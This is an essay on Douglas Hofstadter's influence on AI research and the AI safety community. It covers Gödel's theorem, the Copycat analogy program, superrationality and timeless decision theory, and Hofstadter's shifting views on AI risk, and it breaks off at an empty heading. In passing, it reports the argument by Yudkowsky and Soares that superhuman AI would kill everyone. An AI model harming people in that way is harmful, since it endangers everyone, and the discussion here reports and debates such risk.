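# Douglas Hofstadter's influence on AI researchers and the AI safety community

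## Gödel, Escher, Bach and the researchers it brought into AI

Douglas Hofstadter (born 1945) is an American cognitive scientist at Indiana University who studies how minds form concepts and make analogies. He trained as a physicist, received his doctorate in 1975, and in 1979 published *Gödel, Escher, Bach: an Eternal Golden Braid* (GEB), a book of nearly 800 pages on logic, art, music and the mind. GEB won the Pulitzer Prize for general nonfiction in 1980 and a National Book Award. Many people who later worked in artificial intelligence say that reading it when they were young led them into the field. Its admirers also include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the forum LessWrong and was among the first to write at length about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

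Hofstadter wrote GEB to answer one question, how a self can come out of matter "as selfless as a stone or a puddle". In the preface to the twentieth-anniversary edition, he complained that many readers had taken it for a book about what a logician, an artist and a composer have in common. He published *I Am a Strange Loop* in 2007 largely to make his purpose clear.

### From arithmetic to a self

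The argument rests on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It begins with a formal system, which consists of symbols, a few strings of symbols called axioms, and rules for turning strings into further strings called theorems. Following the rules takes no understanding, so a machine can check a derivation by comparing the shapes of symbols, without knowing that the string 0=0 is about zero.

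Gödel first gave every symbol a code number. In Hofstadter's version, the symbol 0 gets 666 and the equals sign gets 111, so the formula 0=0 becomes 666,111,666. Every formula then has a number, and so does every derivation, since a derivation is a list of formulas. The rules for rewriting strings become operations on numbers. "This string is a theorem" becomes a claim about a number, like "this number is prime" but more complicated, and a system that can express enough arithmetic can express it. Formulas about numbers can therefore also be read as statements about formulas.

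The next step is to construct a formula that is about itself. A formula cannot directly contain its own code number, because the number would be longer than the formula, so Gödel referred to it indirectly. Let $U(x)$ be the formula "putting the number $x$ into the blank of formula number $x$ gives a result that is not a theorem", and let $u$ be the code number of $U$. Filling the blank in $U$ with $u$ gives the sentence $U(u)$, which states that the result of putting $u$ into formula number $u$ is not a theorem. Formula number $u$ is $U$, so that result is $U(u)$ itself, and the sentence amounts to "I am not a theorem of this system". If the system proved $U(u)$, it would have proved a falsehood. A system that proves only truths therefore cannot prove $U(u)$, which means that $U(u)$ is true.

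Hofstadter calls such a path a strange loop. It moves up through the levels of a hierarchy, here from numbers to statements about numbers to statements about those statements, and arrives back at its starting point.

He then applies the pattern to the brain, with neurons in place of the meaningless symbols. Each neuron fires or stays silent according to its inputs, and none of them understands anything. Large patterns of firing, which he calls active symbols, stand for things in the world. He compares the whole to an ant colony, which behaves coherently although no ant has a plan. A brain with symbols for everything around it will come to have one for itself, and that symbol affects what the brain does next, which in turn alters the symbol. In his view, the word "I" refers to this "level-crossing feedback loop". *A New Journey into Hofstadter's Mind*, Scientific American's review of the 2007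 book, describes a crude version the reviewer made at home by pointing a webcam at the screen that showed its picture, which produced a long corridor of screens within screens. A camera has no symbols, though, and Hofstadter treats that sort of feedback as only related to the loop he means.

The first half of the argument is a theorem, and the computer scientist Ernest Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, marvelled at how Hofstadter had explained it to lay readers "with no cheating or inaccuracy". The second half is an analogy, and the loop alone is not enough to support it, since ordinary arithmetic contains Gödel's sentence and nobody supposes that arithmetic has a self. The explanation of a self would have to come mainly from the rest of Hofstadter's picture: perception, symbols, and the self-symbol's influence on behaviour. Gödel's theorem does show that self-reference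 can arise in a system whose parts and rules have nothing to do with selves, which removes one reason for thinking that a mind could not be mechanical. It doesn't show how to build such a mind, and some readers in the 1980s took that as an invitation to try.

### The readers who went into AI

Melanie Mitchell had majored in mathematics, was teaching it at a high school, and had never taken a computer science class when she read GEB. "It just transformed my life," she recalled in the Quanta Magazine podcast interview *Melanie Mitchell Takes AI Research Back to Its Roots*, and she decided that she had to become an AI researcher. She moved from New York to Boston and found computer work at a Harvard astronomy lab, which let her take some classes. She applied to Hofstadter's university and wrote to him, but he did not reply. She waited in line to speak to him after a talk at MIT, but nothing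 came of it, and he did not answer the messages she left at his office. Finally, she reasoned that since he was never in during the day, he must be there at night. She called at ten in the evening and got an invitation for the next day. He hired her as a summer intern and then became her doctoral adviser at the University of Michigan.

Mitchell has also told this story slightly differently. In the Computing Community Consortium's *Interview with Melanie Mitchell Part 1*, she says she learned to program for astronomy internships, became interested in programming and then in AI, and read GEB while still in college. The two accounts differ on how far along she was when she read the book, but in both she sought out Hofstadter, which she probably would not have done without it.

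Dave Cliff's testimony is weaker evidence of the book's influence. Cliff, who was leaving a lectureship at the University of Sussex for MIT's AI laboratory, wrote in Times Higher Education's *Speaking Volumes* (1997) that GEB "gave me a career". He had read it at eighteen, when he should have been revising for his A levels. But he had already swapped art for maths so that he could apply for computer science degrees, so some sort of career in computing was likely anyway. The book gave him a respectable reason for his odd choice of subjects and turned him toward computer models of thought. He added that he had never reread it and suspected he "would just pick holes in it".

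In May 2014, about twenty Google engineers met Hofstadter to hear his opinion of AI research, which alarmed him. As they introduced themselves, several said that reading GEB at a young age had spurred their careers. Mitchell was in the room and recorded what they said. People introducing themselves to a famous author are apt to mention his book, so this group can't be used to estimate how common GEB's influence is at Google or in the wider field.

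These accounts all omit readers who loved GEB but did not go into AI, and people similar to Mitchell or Cliff who went into AI without reading it, so they can't be used to estimate how many researchers the book added. Its readers were also not a random group. The science writer John Horgan, in *Chapter Two* of his book on the mind-body problem, remarks that one has to study GEB rather than read it, and that he feels lazy and guilty when he skips the exercises. Anyone who gets through it at eighteen was already a promising candidate for a computer science degree. The accounts therefore support only the modest claim that GEB prompted some researchers to choose AI and, in Mitchell's case, also determined whom she would work with.

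GEB may have drawn people into AI only for a time. Davis, writing in the mid-1990s, still recommended the book to his students but did not think any of them read it any more. By then the field had also moved away from Hofstadter. James Somers, in a profile excerpted in The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), described mainstream researchers as wanting machines to perform by any means, "with little regard for psychological plausibility". Many people who came to AI through GEB must have found that the available jobs had little to do with the book.

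Hofstadter has been lukewarm about his role in drawing people into AI. When an interviewer suggested that he had inspired many students to take up computing and AI, he said that he was pleased, but that he had "no interest in computers". This is probably an exaggeration, since he had earlier called computers the ultimate tool for exploring creativity and beauty, and he has spent decades supervising people who write programs. He is interested in thinking, and uses the programs to test theories about it.

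His doctoral students pursued that interest in different ways. Mitchell developed Copycat for her dissertation, Robert French wrote Tabletop, another model of analogy-making, and Gary McGraw worked on Letter Spirit, a project on designing alphabets in a consistent style. David Chalmers wrote his dissertation on consciousness and became one of the best-known philosophers of mind, chiefly for arguing that no account of physical processes explains why there is any experience at all, a view close to the opposite of Hofstadter's.

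### Copycat

Copycat turned ideas from GEB into a working program. In *The Copycat Project*, an MIT memo that set out the plan, Hofstadter (1984) traced the program's central component, a network of concepts, to chapter XIX of the book. He held that analogy drives all cognition and wanted to study it in the smallest possible world, an "ideal gas" of analogies, so he chose strings of letters.

If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Nearly everyone says ijl, replacing the last letter with its successor. The same rule fails for xyz, because z has no successor. Many people answer xya, but Hofstadter and Mitchell stipulated that the alphabet does not wrap around, because they wanted the solver to get stuck. One could answer xyd, or leave xyz unchanged because it contains no c. One could also answer wyz, because abc starts the alphabet and xyz ends it. On this reading, a corresponds to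 z and c to x, and the second string runs backwards, so instead of moving c up a letter, one moves x down a letter.

*The Copycat Project* (Hofstadter and Mitchell, 1995), a long chapter that shares the memo's main title, explains how the program can do this. The program has a network of roughly 60 concepts, the Slipnet, which includes the letters and concepts such as *successor*, *predecessor*, *leftmost* and *opposite*. A concept gains activation when it seems relevant and then loses it. The shorter the link between two concepts, the more easily one can stand in for the other, a substitution Hofstadter calls a slippage. Each link also has a label, which is itself a concept in the network. Links labeled *opposite* join *successor* to *predecessor* and *left* to *right*. When *opposite* becomes active, both links shrink, so one reversal makes the next one easier.

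The work on the strings falls to codelets, small pieces of code that each do one trivial job: propose a bond between neighbouring letters, estimate how well it fits, build it, break up a rival. They wait in a pool, and each has an urgency. Leaving temperature aside for a moment, the program picks codelet $i$ next with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

where $u_i$ is its urgency. There is no executive. The randomness has a purpose: a program that always ran the most urgent codelet would never look into anything that seemed unpromising at first.

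Temperature, on a scale from 0 to 100, measures how little coherent structure the program has built so far, and it controls how random the program's choices are. If one object in the problem is twice as salient as another, a codelet is twice as likely to go to it at a middling temperature. At a high temperature the codelet is almost equally likely to go to either, and at a low one it favours the more salient object by much more than two to one. The search therefore starts out scattered and becomes more decisive as the program builds structure. Copycat's temperature can go back up, whereas in simulated annealing, an older optimisation method, the temperature falls on a fixed schedule.

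*The Role of Computational Temperature in a Computer Model of Concepts*, a 1989 conference paper by Mitchell and Hofstadter, shows one successful run on the xyz problem screen by screen. The temperature starts at 100. Codelets bond neighbouring letters, match c with z because both are rightmost, group each string as a rising sequence, and form the rule "replace rightmost letter by successor of rightmost letter". These structures are consistent, so the temperature falls nearly to zero. But the program cannot apply the rule to z. The temperature jumps back to 100, which makes existing structures easy to break, while the concept Z becomes highly active and activation spreads to *alphabetic-last* and then *alphabetic-first*. A match between a and z, previously too improbable to matter, becomes possible, along with two slippages, *leftmost* to *rightmost* and *first* to *last*. These lead the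 program to rebuild xyz as a falling sequence that starts from the right, and the temperature drops to 60 and then lower. The program translates the rule into "replace leftmost letter by predecessor of leftmost letter" and answers wyz.

This happened rarely. In 1989 the program more often answered xyd, xyz or yyz, and on most runs it either never matched a with z or soon dropped the match.

The answer wyz counts as deeper than the others because all its reversals agree and are instances of one abstract idea, whereas yyz swaps left for right but keeps *successor*, and so carries the reversal only half way. Hofstadter and Mitchell built a preference for such answers into the program by giving each concept a fixed "conceptual depth", roughly its distance from what one can perceive directly. *Opposite* is deeper than *successor*, which is deeper than the letter a. Deep concepts stay active longer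 and slip less easily. Long after adding temperature to the program, they realised that its final value could also be used to score the answer, since a low temperature means the answer rests on a lot of strong, consistent structure.

Hofstadter and Mitchell set the depths by hand, based on their own sense of which concepts tend to matter, so a low final temperature on wyz partly reflects their taste. Mitchell also gave the same kind of problem to human subjects, and in the Computing Community Consortium interview she said the program's answers agreed with theirs only "to some extent". Still, nobody wrote wyz into the code. The program reached it through thousands of small random choices with no central control, which is how GEB describes ants and neurons.

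Many people doubted that any of this applied beyond letters. Hofstadter and Mitchell argued that *successor* stood in for any relation, such as "parent of" or "employed by". The psychologists Burns and Holyoak (1994) pointed out that Copycat solved only letter-string problems, which made it hard to compare with rival models such as Holyoak's own ACME. In *Re: Creative Machines*, a post to the 1990s futurist mailing list Extropians, Hal Finney (1997) found the work interesting but was sceptical that it would generalise. His scepticism about the program seems right, because Copycat does not learn and begins every run in the same state.

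The idea of slippage has outlasted the program. In *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence*, Mitchell (2021) still defended Copycat's main principle, that working out what a situation consists of and mapping it onto another are a single process that AI systems should not separate. In October 2026, *ARCANA* (Chen, Wang and Wang, 2026) retold the xyz problem to explain slippage. It presented 200 grid puzzles that encode real-world scenes, such as melting ice, and a reasoning procedure for large language models that drew on Copycat. With this procedure, the models solved several puzzles that they had failed under direct prompting. *ARCANA* used Copycat's ideas to guide a language model, whereas Hofstadter had proposed Copycat's architecture as a general one for perception and thought.

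Although Copycat descends from GEB, it surprisingly has no representation of itself, and it found its analogies without a strange loop. Its temperature only roughly measures its own progress. In a dissertation under Hofstadter, Marshall (1999) tried to add the missing self-representation with Metacat, an extension of Copycat that keeps track of its own processing and looks for patterns in it.

### Language models and the missing loop

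The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) made a similar observation about much more powerful systems in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, a blog post of 1 September. Like many others who read GEB when young, he had come away thinking that the secret of intelligence, and so of AI, would have a lot to do with self-reference. AI systems now outperform most people at most well-defined intellectual tasks, yet nobody needed to build self-reference into their networks, hardware or training. He considers two possible exceptions. Developers give a model instructions about its role and identity, but intelligent behaviour does not require them. A language model also takes its own output as input while it writes, which he dismisses as "just dynamical feedback".

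The models can discuss themselves and Gödel's theorem. Aaronson argues that this ability came from the same training that lets them discuss Pokémon and plate tectonics. He sees a precedent in computing, where programs can take their own code as input. No engineer had to add that feature, because any machine general enough to run arbitrary programs already has it. The famous uses of self-reference in logic were proofs that some system or algorithm cannot exist. Aaronson thinks AI has vindicated a different old idea, that intelligence is largely prediction and prediction is largely compression. He wants to discard the idea that convincing conversation would need explicit self-reference, as geocentrism and phlogiston were discarded, though he allows that consciousness may yet turn out to have something to do with self-reference.

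He also states the obvious reply, that a strange loop might emerge in a language model without being engineered, and that nothing in GEB requires an engineer to put it there. He answers by asking whether anyone who had not grown up on GEB would find this a useful way to think about language models.

The people who designed formal systems for arithmetic did not build self-reference into them. Russell and Whitehead worked hard to keep it out, and Gödel found it there anyway. On Hofstadter's view, we should likewise expect the blueprint of a mind to contain nothing about selves. Aaronson has refuted a lesson that many readers, including his younger self, took from GEB, but not the book's actual claim.

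The idea survives, but it explains less. If loops arise automatically in any sufficiently rich system, even one with no intelligence, then finding one in a language model would not explain why the model can hold a conversation. To show that the loop explains anything, someone would have to find the model's representation of itself, disable it, and test whether the model then reasons or converses worse about subjects other than itself.

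## What Yudkowsky and LessWrong took from Hofstadter

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American AI researcher who also works on human rationality. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on why they expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky acknowledged in print that Hofstadter influenced his decision theory, but Hofstadter's influence on his prose is hard to prove.

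### Yudkowsky's praise for GEB, and the readers who disagreed

In an old list of recommended books on his website, Yudkowsky called GEB "the best and most beautiful book ever written by the human species". He added that it was sad to think of the 150,000 people who die each day without having read it. The list carries a warning that it may be obsolete, but his praise was nearly as warm in a LessWrong post about admiration. When he asked himself there for examples of awesome things, he thought first of Hofstadter, by which he meant GEB with "a small side order" of the magazine essays. When he first read GEB, he thought he could never write that well. He also said that he disagreed with Hofstadter in many places.

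The organisers of a Reddit read-through of GEB said, without giving a source, that Yudkowsky credited the book with launching his career in AI and cognitive science. The claim is plausible, but this second-hand report is much weaker evidence than Mitchell's detailed account of how she changed careers.

Luke Muehlhauser, another LessWrong writer, abandoned a review of GEB because he found the book too hard to summarize, but he posted the draft. He thought the book's effect on Yudkowsky's writing was easy to see in the koans, the puzzles, the conversational treatment of technical ideas, and the habit of giving a concrete example before the abstract statement. A reader who had just finished the book and thought little of it also concluded that Yudkowsky had got his explanatory style and most of his topics from it. The agreement between an admirer and a sceptic is some evidence of influence,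 and Yudkowsky himself named Hofstadter as someone whose work he could draw on. But the similarities in style could have other sources, since programmers were already fond of koans and puzzles, and many good teachers start with an example.

In the passage that Muehlhauser quoted, Yudkowsky says that one in five scientists, asked at random for a favourite book, will name GEB. A commenter asked for a citation, saying that about a tenth of the scientists they knew, many of them atomic physicists, had heard of the book, and fewer than half of those had read it. Someone else suggested that the figure would be more accurate for mathematicians and computer scientists, but nobody produced a survey.

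*Gödel, Escher, Bach in the age of LLMs*, a more recent LessWrong post, begins by assuming that the forum's readers already know about GEB, though its writer needed ten years and several attempts to finish the book. Other readers never understood why it was so admired. Some already knew the logic and found the book a collection of clever puzzles. One asked what mistake about AI or rationality GEB teaches readers to avoid that something shorter could not, and complained that the book never mentions Bayesian inference, which is central to Yudkowsky's writing. Defenders mostly replied that the book was beautiful or that it was a fine introduction for a fifteen-year-old, which may be true but doesn't answer the question.

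A more serious criticism concerned strange loops. One commenter accused Hofstadter of a kind of essentialism because he explained the mind by comparing it to vastly simpler systems and described the levels in between in much less detail. Another reader objected that self-awareness isn't the difficult part of consciousness, since an animal could have experiences without it. Yudkowsky's admirers evidently didn't accept the book's central thesis without question. Aaronson later criticized the same thesis, though his critique was about intelligence.

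For decision theory, the side order mattered more than GEB.

### Twenty friends and a prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. In June 1983 Hofstadter used his Scientific American column to report what happened when he had twenty friends play it for the magazine's money. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, reprinted the column with later comments. A player's earnings from each pairing were:

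| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | $3 | $0 |
| You defect | $5 | $1 |

Each friend sent in a single choice, which counted against all nineteen others. They could not consult one another, and Hofstadter told them to earn as much as possible for themselves, without caring who came out ahead. If $k$ of the other nineteen cooperate, a cooperator earns $3k$ dollars and a defector earns

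$$5k + (19-k) = 4k + 19.$$

Defecting therefore pays $19+k$ dollars more, whatever the others do. Game theorists say that defection *dominates* cooperation. Yet each player gets $19 if all twenty defect and $57 if all twenty cooperate.

Fourteen players defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. Robert Axelrod, the political scientist known for showing how well cooperation does when players meet repeatedly, defected because he saw no reason to cooperate in a single round. Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate and lost sleep over it, but defected because he could not stop thinking that his choice would not affect anyone else's. Hofstadter had expected a majority to cooperate, and complained that those who did had the wrong reasons. Of the cooperators, Chris Morgan had flipped a coin, and Charles Brenner did not want to go on record in an international journal as a defector.

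Hofstadter's argument for cooperating assumes that all the players are rational, face the same situation, and know this about one another. If reasoning settles the question, it must settle it the same way for everyone, just as two schoolchildren who separately divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. So either all the players cooperate and get $57 each, or all defect and get $19 each. Since each prefers $57, each should cooperate. Hofstadter calls players *superrational* if they reason this way and count on the others to do so too.

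He also checked whether superrational players would do better to randomise. Suppose two players both cooperate with probability $p$. Each expects to earn

$$3p^2 + 5p(1-p) + (1-p)^2 = 1 + 3p - p^2,$$

which rises all the way to $p=1$, so they should cooperate for certain. In other games they should roll dice. Hofstadter imagined an oil trillionaire who offers a billion dollars to one of twenty people, on condition that exactly one of them sends a telegram. If all reason alike and nobody randomises, either twenty telegrams arrive or none, and nobody wins. If each sends one with probability 1/20, each has a little under a 2% chance of the billion.

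He then tried a similar game on his readers. He offered a prize of a million dollars divided by the number of entries, and anyone could claim any number of entries on a single postcard. Superrational readers would each have decided at random whether to enter, with odds that kept nearly all of them out. He estimated that 10,000 readers had thought seriously about the offer. If each had entered once with probability 1/6,667, the expected prize would have been nearly $520,000. Instead, more than 2,000 people wrote in, fourteen of them claiming a googolplex of entries, and the prize shrank to practically nothing. Hal Finney, whose doubts about Copycat came up earlier, did not believe in superrationality either, but he did decide at random. Finney (2006), in *Superrationality*, recalled that he made up a five-digit number, opened a book of random digits with his eyes closed, failed to match it,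 and stayed out.

### Does one player's choice change anything?

The standard objection, which kept Nagel awake, is that the other players' choices do not depend causally on yours. Hofstadter pictured their answers lying in sealed envelopes on your desk. Whatever the envelopes contain, you get more by defecting.

He replied that changing your mind changes what you should expect to find in the other envelopes. Suppose you first calculate 507 divided by 13 as 49, then correct it to 39. The answers in the other envelopes don't change, but you now have reason to think they are 39. Similarly, if you find an argument for defecting compelling, you should expect that equally rational players have also found it compelling and defected.

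Finney agreed that two rational players will do the same thing, but argued that by the usual definition of rationality, both will defect. On this view, Hofstadter's mistake was to treat cooperation as an option for rational players when dominance had already ruled it out. Finney put more weight on a simpler objection, that Hofstadter had failed to convince his own friends and that economists still saw no use for the idea twenty years later.

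Symmetry still leaves two outcomes, and choosing between them requires a rule for imagining what would happen if one chose differently. A dominance reasoner imagines changing one choice while the other nineteen stay fixed, whereas Hofstadter imagines all twenty changing together. Finney's rebuttal relies on the first rule and Hofstadter's argument on the second, so neither refutes the other. But if the players really are identical reasoners, the first rule involves considering outcomes that cannot occur, such as being the only defector.

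Hofstadter's friends, however, were not identical reasoners. Had he talked one of the fourteen defectors round before the deadline, it would have cost that person $25, because a lone convert would have earned $18 instead of $43. A LessWrong discussion produced a better rule. gwern (2012), in *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, had announced a transcription of the essays, and a commenter named orthonormal replied that a player should estimate how many of the others are thinking in this reflexive way, and choose as if for that block only. With the 1983 payoffs, suppose that $m$ players, including you, will all reach the same answer and that $k$ of the rest will cooperate anyway. The block does better by cooperating when

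$$3(m-1+k) > 4k+19, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad m > \frac{22+k}{3}.$$

If everyone else defects, a block of players who all choose alike needs eight of the twenty players to do better by cooperating than by defecting. In 1983 the block probably included hardly anyone besides Hofstadter, who was not playing. Orthonormal would therefore have defected then, but might cooperate with LessWrong veterans.

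Caspar Oesterheld, who later wrote the paper on distant civilisations discussed below, answered that the reverse was nearer the truth. Someone who has just thought of the argument and knows nothing about what others do has only their own choice as evidence, and can learn a lot from it about what the rest will do. Someone who has read surveys of how people play learns much less from their own choice. Oesterheld is right about how much can be learned from the choice, but this hardly justifies cooperating alone in 1983. Hofstadter's friends had a chance to find the argument unprompted, and by his account almost none of them did.

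Hofstadter worried about a different weakness, which he called reverberant doubt. His friend Bob Wolf proposed a game in which twenty people each sit before a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back seems obvious until you suspect that somebody might waver, notice that you are now wavering yourself, and infer that everyone else is too. Hofstadter thought that the tiniest doubt could start this process, and that it would happen faster among clever players. He overstated the problem, because a player who wants the highest expected winnings should hold back as long as there is more than a one-in-ten chance that all nineteen others will. If the others decide independently, each needs only about an 89% chance of holding back.

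### Timeless decision theory

Yudkowsky defended superrationality years before he published a theory of it. In May 2003, Finney explained on the Extropians mailing list that game theorists consider cooperation irrational even when it brings a greater payoff. Yudkowsky (2003) put his disagreement on record in *Status of Superrationality*. He proposed what he called the Golden Law, which holds that similar decision processes give correlated outputs wherever they run, so one should choose as if controlling the output of the abstract process and not just one's own body. He wrote that such a choice called for "a timeless formulation of decision theory".

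Yudkowsky's long paper *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) states in its abstract that the theory "formalizes Hofstadter's 'superrationality'" and lets agents reach mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma under certain circumstances. This is the clearest evidence that Yudkowsky's research drew on Hofstadter.

Most of the paper deals with a different puzzle, Newcomb's problem. A being with an excellent record of prediction offers you a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box. You may take both or only the opaque one. The being has already put a million dollars in the opaque box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. In *causal decision theory*, you judge an act by what it causes, so you should take both boxes, since nothing you do now can change their contents. In *evidential decision theory*, you judge an act by what you would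 expect on learning that you had done it, so you should take only the opaque one.

The evidential rule gives Hofstadter's answer in the prisoner's dilemma, but Yudkowsky thought it failed elsewhere. In his example, a gene makes people both prone to fatal throat abscesses and fond of chewing gum. Among carriers, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among non-carriers, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing gum lowers the risk for both groups, but gum-chewers overall die far more often because most of them carry the gene. A naive evidential reasoner therefore avoids gum, because chewing it would be evidence of having the gene. Hofstadter had asked how much his own choice told him about other people's. That question alone does not distinguish a correlation produced by similar reasoning from one produced by a gene.

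Yudkowsky separated the two by adding a new kind of node to the causal diagrams that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. His post *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* gives the example of two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, both set to compute 123 × 456. If you learn that the first shows 56,088, you know what the second shows, though neither influences the other. Even if you already knew everything about how both calculators are built and set up, you didn't know the result of the calculation, so the diagram needs a node for that result, with an arrow to each display.

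A decision is also the result of a calculation. If $u(o)$ is the value of outcome $o$, the three theories pick the act $a$ with the highest value of, respectively,

$$\sum_o u(o)P(o\mid a), \qquad \sum_o u(o)P(o\mid \hat a), \qquad \sum_o u(o)P(o\mid \hat c=a).$$

The first rule is evidential. The second is causal, and its hat means that you imagine setting the act from outside while leaving its causes alone. The third is the timeless rule, written in the same notation. You imagine setting $c$, the output of the computation you are running, and everything that depends on that output changes with it. In Newcomb's problem the being's prediction changes too, so you take one box. In the gum case the gene does not change, because it affects which computation you run but not what that computation returns, so you chew.

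In the prisoner's dilemma, suppose the other player's computation has probability $p$ of giving the same answer as yours, and that otherwise the other player defects. With Hofstadter's payoffs, cooperating is worth $3p$ on average and defecting is worth 1, so you cooperate if $p$ is above one third. If the other player would otherwise cooperate, the threshold rises to one half. Hofstadter's argument needed a group of ideally rational people, each counting on the others, while Yudkowsky's needs only a sufficient chance that two computations agree, even if both are mediocre. This matters for AI because programs, unlike people, can be copied exactly.

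Yudkowsky acknowledged that the theory was incomplete. He had no general method for drawing the diagram when two computations were only partly alike, or when each was reasoning about the other. One reader of the post used this gap to devise a tournament in which a causal program outscores a timeless one. Each player scores 5 if both cooperate, and a lone defector scores 6. The other entrants run timeless decision theory but cannot tell whether they face one another or your program. They cooperate because half the time they are playing another timeless program. If you enter a timeless program, it also cooperates and scores 5, whereas a causal program defects and scores 6. Yudkowsky called this an interesting dilemma and replied that it could fall outside the class of problems for which he had claimed success, since the entrants were responding to how your program decides as well as to what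 it does. That is a fair defence of the original claim, but the claim then excludes many of the cases in which AI systems would read one another's code.

Some similarities to Hofstadter are much weaker evidence of his influence than that abstract. The two calculators resemble the two schoolchildren dividing 507 by 13, but the post refers readers to Pearl and the literature on Newcomb's problem for background, not to Hofstadter. The post also says that the formula needs a "Godelian diagonal", because the computation has to refer to itself. Yudkowsky may have learned that construction from GEB, but he could have learned it from any logic textbook. Both men also borrowed the word *renormalization* from physics, but Hofstadter used it for reasoners who take one another's reasoning into account all at once, while Yudkowsky used it for correcting some of one's intuitions with others.

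*Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), which Yudkowsky co-wrote, describes programs that can cooperate after proving things about each other's code, with the help of Löb's theorem, a close relative of Gödel's. Self-reference and the prisoner's dilemma were both favourite subjects of Hofstadter's, but that does not show that he suggested combining them.

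gwern called the 1983 essays "possibly the main and original inspiration" for Yudkowsky's ideas about how advanced agents should play such games. The 2003 exchange supports this for the prisoner's dilemma, since it took place under Hofstadter's term. The machinery came from Pearl and from philosophers who had been arguing about Newcomb's problem since 1969.

### Cooperating with distant civilisations

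Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) also credits Hofstadter by name, and applies superrationality far beyond the original game. If the universe is very large, or is one of many, it probably contains civilisations whose members reason much as we do. We will never meet or communicate with them, but some of us care about what happens there, and some of them presumably care about what happens here. Oesterheld argues that if we take their values into account when we act, they are more likely to take ours into account.

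The phrase "more likely" can cause the misunderstanding that Hofstadter tried to prevent with his envelopes. The EA Forum's *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* gives a more careful definition, in which by acting in ways that are good for similar agents, we *learn* that they act in ways that are good for us. Gloor's (2017) summary of the argument, *Multiverse-wide cooperation in a nutshell*, adds that the two decision situations must be alike in whatever is relevant to the choice, above all the payoffs each side expects, but not in details such as the colour of a button.

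That condition is demanding because Oesterheld's players have to estimate how many others there are, how similarly they reason, and what they want, whereas Hofstadter's friends had the payoffs in a letter and knew there were nineteen other players. Oesterheld claims only that we can obtain "at least weak evidence" of what the others want, so his practical advice is general. He recommends that we cooperate more with those around us, promote moral pluralism and moral reflection, and make sure that our descendants take up superrational cooperation, since they will be better placed to work out what distant civilisations value. Much of this would be sensible even if those civilisations didn't exist, so it would be hard to tell from anyone's behaviour whether the argument had persuaded them.

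The work has continued under a new name, evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* lists writings on it up to 2025, some of them about whether human choices are analogous to those of AI systems and whether we can benefit the values of distant AIs. The center hosts Oesterheld's paper but does not currently consider the subject a research priority.

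## How Hofstadter's 2023 change of mind was used in debates about AI risk

While Yudkowsky was warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, Hofstadter thought such AI was too far off to worry about. He assumed that a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does, because a brain is matter that obeys physical law, but he expected this to take hundreds of years. In June 2023 he said in a podcast interview that his belief that it was so far off had collapsed, and people who worried about AI risk began to cite him as a famous sceptic who had changed his mind.

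### What he had expected

Near the end of GEB, Hofstadter guessed at the answers to ten questions about the future of AI. One was whether a chess program would ever be able to beat everyone. He guessed that any program that could do so would also have general intelligence. Eliot Hearst, a psychology professor and chess champion, had persuaded him of this by arguing that no program could match the best humans unless it could recognise abstract patterns. In experiments, strong players recognised what kind of position they were looking at and what strategy it called for, whereas programs searched through huge numbers of possible moves. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, mostly by searching faster, and it could only play chess. Hofstadter later called his guess "dead wrong".

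Hofstadter concluded that chess required less intelligence than he had thought, rather than that computers were cleverer. He wrote that Deep Blue showed chess to be more mechanical than we had realised, just as earlier machines had shown this about calculation. That is reasonable for one game, but someone who says it about every skill a computer acquires can never be proved wrong. Hofstadter also made a more definite claim, writing that he did not expect full human intelligence to emerge from something "far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain".

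Computer-composed music upset Hofstadter more than computer chess. He played a Chopin-style mazurka by EMI, the composer David Cope's program for imitating famous composers, on his piano and found it close enough to Chopin to trouble him deeply. During a lecture at the Eastman School of Music, he had a pianist play a little-known Chopin mazurka and one by EMI, and asked the audience which was which. Many of the music faculty got it wrong. One listener thought the real mazurka had charm but lacked Chopin's usual invention, and that EMI's was clearly genuine. A single pair is a weak test, since about half the audience would get it wrong by guessing, but one would expect professors of composition to do better than that.

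By the end of the 1990s, Hofstadter was worried enough to organise public discussions of the singularity, the idea that self-improving AI will rapidly surpass human intelligence. He held a symposium at Indiana in 1999 and a larger one at Stanford in April 2000, where the panel included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the idea's best-known promoter. In 2006 Hofstadter was a panellist at the first Singularity Summit. He doubted that a singularity would happen in the foreseeable future, and a LessWrong commenter recalled wondering at the time why he wasn't "getting with the program".

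In May 2014 Hofstadter told the Google engineers mentioned earlier, "I am terrified. Terrified." Mitchell described the meeting in a 2019 book, taking most of her other quotations of him from an interview afterwards. He was still very sceptical of Kurzweil, but thought that perhaps only Kurzweil's timescale was wrong, and that computers might become smarter than people before anyone noticed. He did not want his children to be "left in the dust". The engineers seemed mystified and even embarrassed. Several expected human-level AI within thirty years, and the prospect did not frighten them.

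His public comments were much calmer. In a Quartz Q&A when he was 72, he explained why he thought AI was far from intelligent. In 2022 he published a set of silly questions that GPT-3, an early large language model, had answered with nonsense. He concluded that there were "no concepts behind the GPT-3 scenes", only a vast amount of absorbed text, but added that the field was changing fast and that he could not predict where it would go.

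### The interview

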